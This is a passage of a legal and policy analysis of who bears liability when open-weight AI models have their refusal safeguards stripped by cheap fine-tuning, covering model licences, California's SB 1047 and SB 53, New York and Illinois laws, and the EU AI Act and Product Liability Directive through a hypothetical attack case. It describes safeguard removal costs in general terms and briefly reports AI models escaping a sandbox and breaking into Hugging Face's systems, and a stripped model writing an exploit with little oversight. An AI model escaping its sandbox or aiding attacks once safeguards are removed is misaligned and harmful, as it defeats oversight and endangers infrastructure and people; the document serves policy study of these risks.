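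Use policies also influence how developers build their models. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes developers filtering training data and training models to refuse requests, both to reflect what their policies forbid. But Henderson and Lemley found that models would readily give medical, legal and financial advice despite policies against it. Even so, a published policy lets outsiders check whether a developer has tried to prevent the uses it prohibits.

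A use restriction may also affect a later dispute over fault. If a victim sues the developer, the developer can cite the clause as evidence that it never authorised the harmful use. The victim can answer that the clause proves the developer expected people to strip the model's safeguards, and that an unenforced ban is a poor precaution. It is hard to predict which argument would persuade a court, but the victim's seems at least as good.

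As a compromise, Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching a use policy. They also suggest that hosts make people acknowledge the terms before downloading, which would address one weakness of contracts because everyone who downloaded from that host would have agreed to the terms. The terms would not bind people who got the model from a friend or another site, and the use policy would abandon the principle that made Apache 2.0 open source.

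Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid, because a statute applies to everyone, whether or not they accepted a licence. California's AI Transparency Act combines statute and contract. It requires developers to include a contract term obliging licensees to keep a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the model. Because the statute imposes the duty to stop, that duty doesn't depend entirely on the contract, but someone still has to find the licensee.

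Legislators could also deter companies from writing terms that courts won't enforce, since companies currently risk very little by doing so. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. A broad penalty might lead developers to drop safety clauses of doubtful enforceability along with anti-competitive ones, unless the law treated the two differently.

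### The standard case under each licence

Suppose Lab A released its model under Meta's terms and B clicked to accept them before stripping the model's safeguards. B has then broken the contract by removing the refusals, and again by sharing the result. Under OpenRAIL-M, B complies with the licence if the use restrictions stay attached to the copy. Under Apache 2.0, B has not breached the licence.

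D downloads B's copy from C. If the download page shows no licence terms, D probably hasn't agreed to any, whichever licence A chose. Even if D had accepted a licence, it would add little because D's attack is already illegal.

A could sue B under Meta's terms but would probably lose money. If the case costs $300,000 and A wins all $100,000 that B owns, A loses $200,000 and the victims receive nothing. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter B much either, because B has so little to lose.

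B's promise to cover claims against A is nearly worthless for the same reason, but the promise matters much more when the modifier has money. Suppose a software company worth $1 billion had adapted A's model for its customers, accidentally weakened the refusals, and published the version that D used. If the victims recovered $50 million from A, A could try to recover the whole sum from that company. This would give the company a strong reason to test its changes, but it would also give A less reason to make its safeguards durable. The clause therefore puts most of the burden on legitimate businesses and very little on people like B.

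The choice of licence probably makes the most practical difference to C. Under Meta's terms, A can tell C that B's copy breaks the licence and ask for its removal, and C can agree within hours without deciding whether copyright protects weights. Under Apache 2.0, A cannot make that complaint and would have to rely on C's own content rules. Even under Meta's terms, C has no obvious legal duty to remove the copy.

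## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

Unlike a licence, a statute can bind people who never agreed to it. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over both the models they released and cheaply modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws covering roughly the same class of models, but none includes that duty.

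### Which models and copies the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing. These thresholds would have left out some capable open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took 2.1 million GPU hours to train. Even if each GPU performed 10^15 operations per second, which is a generous assumption, the total would be less than a tenth of 10^26 FLOP.

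Under the bill, developers also had duties over "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier who fine-tuned a model with more computing than that, and spent more than $10 million on it, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. The European Union later set a computing threshold for modifiers too.

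Anthropic's removal of safeguards from GLM-5.3, the most expensive example so far, cost $4,400 and took 2,200 GPU hours, or about 8 × 10^21 FLOP at the same generous rate. The bill's thresholds were more than 2,000 times higher in dollars and more than 3,000 times higher in computing, so responsibility for a stripped copy would have stayed with the original developer.

SB 1047 seems to have been intended to make the original developer answer for lightly fine-tuned copies of its model. But the clause on these copies covers only those made with at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a $200 fine-tune, so the original developer answers for expensive modifications but not for cheap ones. This looks like a drafting slip, perhaps because someone carried the cost condition over from the definition of a covered model.

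Lab A could have raised the point in court, but might not have succeeded. The bill listed "removing safeguards" among the modifications whose risks a developer had to assess. The developer's duties also covered harm that the original model "materially enabled", which arguably includes harm done with a stripped copy.

### What reasonable care would have involved

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", including the risk from later modifications. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the model, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, it would also have had to pay for an independent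 audit every year.

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other harms of similar severity also counted. Fake nudes and synthetic abuse images, the best-documented harms from modified open models, would not have qualified.

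The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of the marginal risk argument. But other covered models did not count as "elsewhere", so a lab could not excuse itself by showing that a rival's equally large model gave out the same dangerous information.

To decide whether a developer had been careful enough, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it followed the protocol, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. This matters most for the comparison with other developers, because otherwise ignoring copies with their safeguards removed might look reasonable if every lab did it.

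The state's Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. The penalty for a first violation that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to up to 30 per cent for later violations. The Attorney General could also seek damages.

Two further provisions would have made these costs harder to avoid. One would have voided contract terms that made people take on liability under the bill in exchange for using the developer's products. Meta's indemnity clause, which makes users cover claims against Meta, would have been void for that liability. A developer could then not have shifted it to an honest software company that had accidentally weakened the model's refusals. This would have given the developer more reason to make the safeguards durable, but the software company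 less reason to test its changes. The other provision would have let a court disregard a corporate structure that a developer had unreasonably set up to avoid liability, such as a subsidiary with almost no assets.

### The dispute over modified copies

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of SB 1047 lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents. A common objection was that no developer can foresee every modification of its model. *California Reframes AI Regulations*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, still raised this objection after the bill's defeat, calling SB 1047 "deeply flawed" and citing liability for damage done with a developer's model as an example.

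Legislators made several changes that helped open-source developers. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP regardless of cost. The final bill added the $100 million condition for original models and the $10 million condition for fine-tuned ones. It limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, since no developer can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. It also reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board that would approve changes to the thresholds.

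The $10 million condition protected people who modify models but not those who publish them. Each time it exempted a modifier, the original developer became responsible for another modified copy.

Supporters of the bill could reply that it asked only for reasonable care. The Senate committee's analysis notes that California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so a victim can try to sue a careless developer even without SB 1047. Reasonable care also doesn't require developers to foresee everything. But a developer that publishes weights can be almost certain that somebody will remove the refusals, and OpenAI showed with gpt-oss that developers can test for this in advance.

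If a developer's test shows that a stripped copy of its model could help someone kill thousands of people, more refusal training won't solve the problem, and the tamper-resistance methods tested so far won't reliably solve it either. The developer might have to filter its data and train again, or keep the weights private. Opponents could reasonably call this a ban on publishing some models, and supporters could reasonably answer that nobody should publish a model like that. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely such a model is, and NTIA found in 2024 that the evidence was thin.

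Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), he also called for rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. His objections did not settle whether an original developer should be responsible for a copy stripped of its safeguards.

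### The standard case under SB 1047

Suppose Lab A spent $150 million on computing to train its model, and D used B's stripped copy to attack a power company in California.

In version one, the $50 million of damage is a tenth of the threshold for critical harm, so the attack would not alone be evidence that A had broken the law. But the Attorney General could seek a penalty for any violation that caused property damage. If A had never tested what a copy without safeguards could do, and a court found that this failure led to the attack, A could have been liable even though the damage was below the threshold.

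The $2 billion of damage in version two would have counted as critical harm under the bill. If A had tested a stripped copy, found no unreasonable risk and taken at least as much care as similar labs, it would probably have owed nothing, and the victims would have borne almost the whole loss. If A had been careless, it would have faced a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation, plus damages that could have been far larger. The penalty would have gone into a state enforcement fund. The bill's enforcement section did not specify how any damages would reach the victims.

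B would have owed nothing under either version of the bill, because spending $200 on fine-tuning would not have made B a developer. C would have had no duties as a host of model files. The bill would have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power, but only when a customer used enough to train a covered model.

Shavell proposes extending liability to another party with assets when the injurer is judgment-proof, which supports this allocation. The $10 million threshold also separates modifiers fairly well by their ability to pay, since a company that spends that much on fine-tuning probably has money to pay damages. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because removing every refusal can cost a few hundred dollars. The bill also gave B no new reason to avoid the harm, although B could have done so more cheaply than A.

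A is also outside the United States. The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on location, but California would still have had to establish its authority over A and collect the money. This would have seriously limited the bill, since several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A foreign lab that also sells hosted access in California has business there to protect, but one that only publishes weights may not.

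### What SB 53 requires instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose conclusions appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The Assembly committee describes it as narrower than SB 1047 and as using transparency to keep developers accountable. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, is more critical, describing it as a law that gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

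*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever they cost. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A lab that gives its weights away may well fall into this second group, because free downloads bring in no revenue.

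Publishing weights clearly triggers these duties, since the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The law mostly does not cover what happens after that. Fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold only if "the developer applies" it. To become a frontier developer, a person must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing. On the most natural reading, B does not qualify, and neither does a company that spends $50 million adapting A's model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 would have treated that company as a developer. Under SB 53, the company has no duties for the modified model, and A has no duty to take care over it.

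A still has to consider stripped copies to some extent. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. If stripping the model would foreseeably lead to such an incident, a large developer's framework should cover that risk. But SB 1047 in effect required a test on a stripped copy, while this law doesn't, and the cybersecurity measures it requires protect only "unreleased" weights.

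SB 53's definition is stricter than SB 1047's in one respect. A developer can exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. This rules out general-purpose models of any size, whereas a smaller open model could have counted as a source under SB 1047.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might break this rule by telling the public that its safeguards cannot be removed when its own tests have shown that they can. The rule gives developers a modest incentive to describe tamper resistance accurately and places almost no burden on honest ones.

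Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. One type is an unauthorised modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. This definition suits a hacker tampering with a private model, but it applies poorly to open weights. If A used an Apache 2.0 licence, it authorised every modification in advance. If it used Meta's terms, which forbid removing safeguards, B's modification was arguably unauthorised. A developer could therefore reduce its reporting duties by choosing a more permissive licence, which the legislators are unlikely to have intended.

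Even serious incidents can fall outside the definition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, and that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government gains some power to check their claims. This evidence is worth having because the public knows so little about what developers spend on safeguards. However, the law makes developers pay for the information but leaves the cost of the harm with victims.

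### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed differed more from SB 53. It counted harm only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Given the thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face, a court might well have decided that stripping safeguards is a probable consequence of publishing weights. New York then amended the Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended version as sharing a template with the California and Illinois laws.

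Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first of these laws to require independent audits. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53's wording on fine-tuning almost exactly, so this law doesn't cover a modifier like B either. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework. If the framework does not mention copies stripped of their safeguards, a developer could pass the audit without testing one.

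The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the state laws' reporting periods and penalties, and Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the start date of the Illinois audits. The table also includes SB 1047 for comparison.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care over stripped copies | Yes | No | No | No |
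| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training computing cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of training computing cost | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| State can seek damages for the harm | Yes | No | No | No |

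SB 53 would have no effect on version one of the standard case, because the $50 million in damage is far below the $1 billion threshold and nobody was hurt. The damage in version two exceeds $1 billion, but SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight", so it would not cover an attack that D directed. SB 1047, by contrast, also covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions.

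D might have left the stripped model to work alone. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 wrote an exploit with so little human attention that a court might not call that attention meaningful oversight. In that case, A would have to report the incident after discovering it. If A failed to report it, A could owe up to $1 million, which is 0.05 per cent of the damage. If A reported it on time and had followed its framework, A would owe nothing under SB 53, however easily B had removed the safeguards.

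### Exemptions for open-source developers

In 2026, open-source developers won a clearer exemption from a California law unrelated to dangerous models, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025. The act requires companies that provide operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Slater explains that this suits Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, and those versions may have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code.

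Legislators responded with a 2026 bill, AB 1856, that limits the duties to stand-alone consumer apps and operating systems and exempts anyone who distributes such software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater thinks this matches duties to control well, because companies with the necessary accounts and infrastructure can still provide the age signal.

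The same exemption would work badly in a law on model safeguards. Another company can often collect ages if a Linux volunteer doesn't, but if A leaves out a safeguard, there may be no later company able to add one that B cannot remove. A licence-based exemption would also excuse the developer before it publishes the weights, which is the only time it has full control of the model.

### Newsom's 2026 proposals

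In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations for much stronger rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a system in which the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had recently signed bills creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, so part of the legal basis for this testing already exists.

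None of these main proposals is specific to open weights, and they would affect open weights very differently. A shutdown order would work for a hosted model. A could comply with one by closing its service and withdrawing its weights from Hugging Face, but B's copy and every other downloaded copy would keep running. SB 1047 had therefore limited its shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

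Mandatory standards could do more, because they can apply before a developer publishes the weights. If California required every developer of a large open-weight model to strip the safeguards from a copy and test it, A would pay for the kind of test that OpenAI ran voluntarily. The state would still have to decide which results should block a release, and whether A should compensate people later harmed by a model that passed.

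Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Congress could still override such state laws.

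## European Union rules on modified models and defective products

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for large AI models, which apply to any developer that releases a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act requires the original developer of a powerful model to assess and reduce the model's risks. The new Product Liability Directive sets out when a business must compensate people hurt by a defective product, and it covers software released after 9 December 2026. Both laws are easier to apply to Lab A than to B.

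### Duties along the chain

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot. The company that develops a general-purpose model and releases it in the EU is the model's "provider", and a company that builds a product around the model is the provider of that system.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers. Every provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give product builders the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes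 systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold.

Placing the heaviest duties on the original developer avoids the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues found when a weak rule applies only to adapters. It also leaves hosts and modifiers with few duties, because a host does not become the provider of a model someone else uploads, and most modifiers do not become providers either.

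### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider, so the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, addressed the question in guidelines in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

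For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the line is therefore

10^26 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP,

which is about eight million times less. Even Anthropic's removal of safeguards from GLM-5.3, at about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, would be some 4,000 times below the line. Crossing it would cost about $18 million at the GPU speed and price assumed for Anthropic's work.

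If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Anthropic's work would still fall below both thresholds.

The Commission made the test relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computing for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat large and small models unequally. It also reasoned that an original developer cannot foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. Removing refusals takes little computing and is entirely foreseeable, so by the same reasoning the original developer remains responsible for it.

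The amount of computing a modification uses also understates how much it can add to a model's abilities. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research on methods for improving a finished model. Most of the methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. A modifier could make a model much more capable, as well as more likely to comply with harmful requests, without coming near the one-third threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications are among those that need the least computing.

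The Commission still has some room to act against a developer who strips safeguards, because the one-third threshold is only an indication and removing every refusal arguably changes a model's systemic risk a great deal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the same page states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and gives the one-third test as the measure, so the Commission would find it awkward to tell B that it had become a provider.

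The rule has not changed since. In May 2026 the Commission was still offering the July 2025 text of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the July 2026 amendments to the Act's chapter on these models do not address the question. The Commission expects to revisit its approach as modifiers use more computing, but that would catch larger modifications, not those that need little computing.

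### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation, inform product builders or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify for these exemptions, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying.

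Meta's older Llama licences would fail this test because the Commission disqualifies licences that set special terms for companies with very many users. Charging for commercial use also ends the exemption. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that collecting personal data in exchange for access ends it too, unless the data serves only security. A developer may still, for safety reasons, verify who is downloading a model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly.

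The Commission allows more use restrictions than the Open Source Initiative does. A licence can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and objective. But the guidelines require that anyone be free to modify the model, so a developer that copies Meta's clause against removing safeguards might lose the exemption.

Losing the exemption would mainly mean more paperwork. Below the systemic-risk level, the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require any developer, open or closed, to build in safeguards. Above that level, the exemption does not apply, and open-weight developers have the same duties as closed ones.

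A model's classification therefore matters a great deal. At the generous GPU speed assumed earlier, gpt-oss-120b took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, slightly below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. It also won't exempt a sufficiently powerful model on the basis of good safeguards, which is sensible when anyone can remove them.

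### What developers must assume about tampering

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce the risks but does not explain how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, provides the detail, and companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

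The Code requires developers to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take into account how they will release the model. When they test for dangerous abilities, they must try as hard as the people likely to misuse the model could, which can include fine-tuning it. For an open-weight model, this comes close to requiring the test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

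The Code sets no numerical threshold for "robust enough", such as the number of fine-tuning steps or the amount of attack spending a safeguard must withstand. Under a strict reading, refusal training alone would not be enough, so developers of dangerous models would have to filter their training data or keep the weights private. A lenient reading would let them describe the weakness, add some refusal training and release the weights. The Commission has to choose between these readings, and its choice will make an enormous difference to developers' costs.

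### The ban on undressing tools

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned certain AI systems that make child abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes three prohibited acts: marketing a system for this purpose, marketing one without reasonable measures to prevent such use, and using a system to make this material. Free and open-source systems are not exempt.

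The ban introduced by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the closest EU law comes to requiring particular safeguards. The regulation suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, refusal training and output filters. Many of the undressing tools that AI Forensics found on Hugging Face seem clearly to fall under the ban.

The ban is harder to apply to image models whose safeguards have been stripped. A system without adequate safeguards breaks the ban only if it produces the material foreseeably and "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't specify whether fine-tuning away a refusal is significant. It could count as significant because of its effect, in which case the original developer is responsible only for the model as released, or as insignificant because it takes a few minutes, in which case the developer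 needs safeguards that withstand it. The regulation does direct authorities to consider the release strategy, including open-source release, when they judge what a developer should do about reported circumvention.

The ban also has gaps downstream. It covers AI systems, and an add-on file that lets a model generate one woman's face may not count as one on its own. The ban on use applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so ordinary criminal law would have to deal with most people who make these images.

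### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model providers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

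The European Commission's responsible body, the AI Office, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission had previously said that technical discussions with companies would remain its first tool. The Commission's tone hardened after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was describing such incidents as the rules' first test.

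A recall of open weights would not stop downloaded copies from running, and the shutdown orders that Newsom proposed have the same weakness. The Commission's most useful power over open weights is testing a model before release, but 36 people can do little of this testing.

National authorities share responsibility for enforcing the rules on banned systems, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single contact point was, according to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

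### The new Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate injured people, who have to rely on liability law. The EU rewrote that law in 2024 with a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before then, so the directive does not cover them.

Liability under the directive is strict. Victims must show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Only individuals can claim, so a business cannot recover under the directive when a hacker damages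 its systems. Claims are limited to death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, even when it is downloaded, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Courts will have to decide whether these rules cover bare weights, which do nothing until other software runs them. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion protects a student who shares a fine-tuned model, but a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid service has a much weaker claim to it.

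A business that builds a commercial product is liable for defective components, including free ones. Suppose a company sells a health app based on an open-weight model, and its fine-tuning has accidentally weakened the model's refusals. If the app recommends a dangerous dose and injures a patient, the company has to pay, however careful it was. It may be able to recover some of the money from the original developer, but only if that developer acted commercially and the component was defective. An indemnity clause like Meta's could shift the cost back to the app company, since the directive protects victims, not businesses, from such clauses.

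The arrangement gives app companies a good reason to test their changes and to prefer models that are hard to damage by accident. Original developers might respond to that demand by spending more on the modest kind of tamper resistance that already works. The arrangement does nothing to discourage people who deliberately strip safeguards from models and give the models away.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules do not define a substantial modification, a change qualifies if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and if it also increases the risk. There is no computing threshold, so a $200 fine-tune could qualify. But if the original developer follows the Code of Practice and covers the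 removal of refusals in its risk assessment, it has foreseen that modification, and the downstream developer who makes it may not count as the new manufacturer.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* relies on the directive to make deployers of modified models liable. That is too broad, because the directive applies to businesses that supply products, not to those that only use them.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which each member state must pass by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't invoke the directive against a private company. They have to use the older national law or seek compensation from the state for the delay. National laws may also differ on whether manufacturers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. This defence would not help A much, since it is widely known in the industry that refusals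 can be removed.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Victims who fall outside the directive can still sue for negligence under national law, but they usually have to prove both that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused their harm. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

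Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament steering the proposal, opposed the withdrawal, and consumer and civil society groups asked the Commission for new liability rules. In a 2025 study for the Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini went further and argued for strict liability for high-risk AI systems.

Reviving the old text would help only some victims of stripped models. If A's model were part of a high-risk system, the text might let them prove that A never tested a stripped copy. Most general-purpose models are not part of such systems, and a presumption about A's fault would be hard to maintain once B had altered the model and D had used it for a crime. A strict liability rule could avoid the argument about fault, but legislators would have to extend it explicitly to general-purpose models and to harm done with modified copies.

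### Three ways to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues consider what governments should do about people who modify models. They compare duties on the modifiers, duties on original developers to limit harmful modification, and voluntary guidance combined with clearer liability law.

Rules that apply directly to modifiers might require them to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. A modifier of open weights is well placed to do this, since it has the whole model and knows what it changed. But there are thousands of modifiers around the world, from individuals to multinationals, and compliance would cost small ones proportionately more. Companies that had no wish to weaken the model are the most likely to comply.

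A narrower duty could depend on a modification's purpose and effect instead of the amount of computing it uses. For example, the law could forbid people to publish a copy of a systemic-risk model after deliberately removing its safeguards, with an exception for vetted researchers. This rule would not affect a hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes. B might ignore the rule or hide, but C would have a clear legal reason to take B's copy down. Deciding who counts as a researcher would be difficult, and the rule would burden people who want an unrestricted model for harmless reasons.

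Duties on original developers are easier to enforce because there are few such companies and most have money. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can screen customers' data and refuse some modifications, but one that publishes weights can act only before release. Williams and colleagues warn that such duties may make developers too restrictive, and may leave a regulator unable to intervene if the developer's measures fail. The second problem is close to certain when the measure is refusal training and the weights are open.

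Guidance is cheap and could prevent accidents, though it would have no effect on B. Many companies don't realise that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a recommended test would help them.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, placing some duties on original developers wherever governments regulate them, and preparing for targeted duties on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense, but the evidence on fine-tuning suggests that modifiers of any open-weight model can already raise it that far if the original contains dangerous knowledge. For the most capable models, the targeted duties should probably come sooner than the EU's one-third rule allows.

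### The standard case in the EU

Suppose that A released its model after 9 December 2026 and that D's attack did its damage in the EU. The two laws would treat the parties as follows:

| Party | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Must test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Liable if it acted commercially and the model was defective |
| B, the modifier | Far below the one-third line, so no provider duties | Outside the directive if B shared the copy as a hobby |
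| C, the host | Not the provider of models that others upload | Probably not liable |
| D, the attacker | No relevant duty | Not liable as a manufacturer, though liable under ordinary law |

The AI Act applies to A, even though A is outside the EU, if it offers the weights for download in the EU as a business. Because the model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP, A can't use the open-source exemption and must appoint a representative in the EU before release. The representative must keep A's documents for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions.

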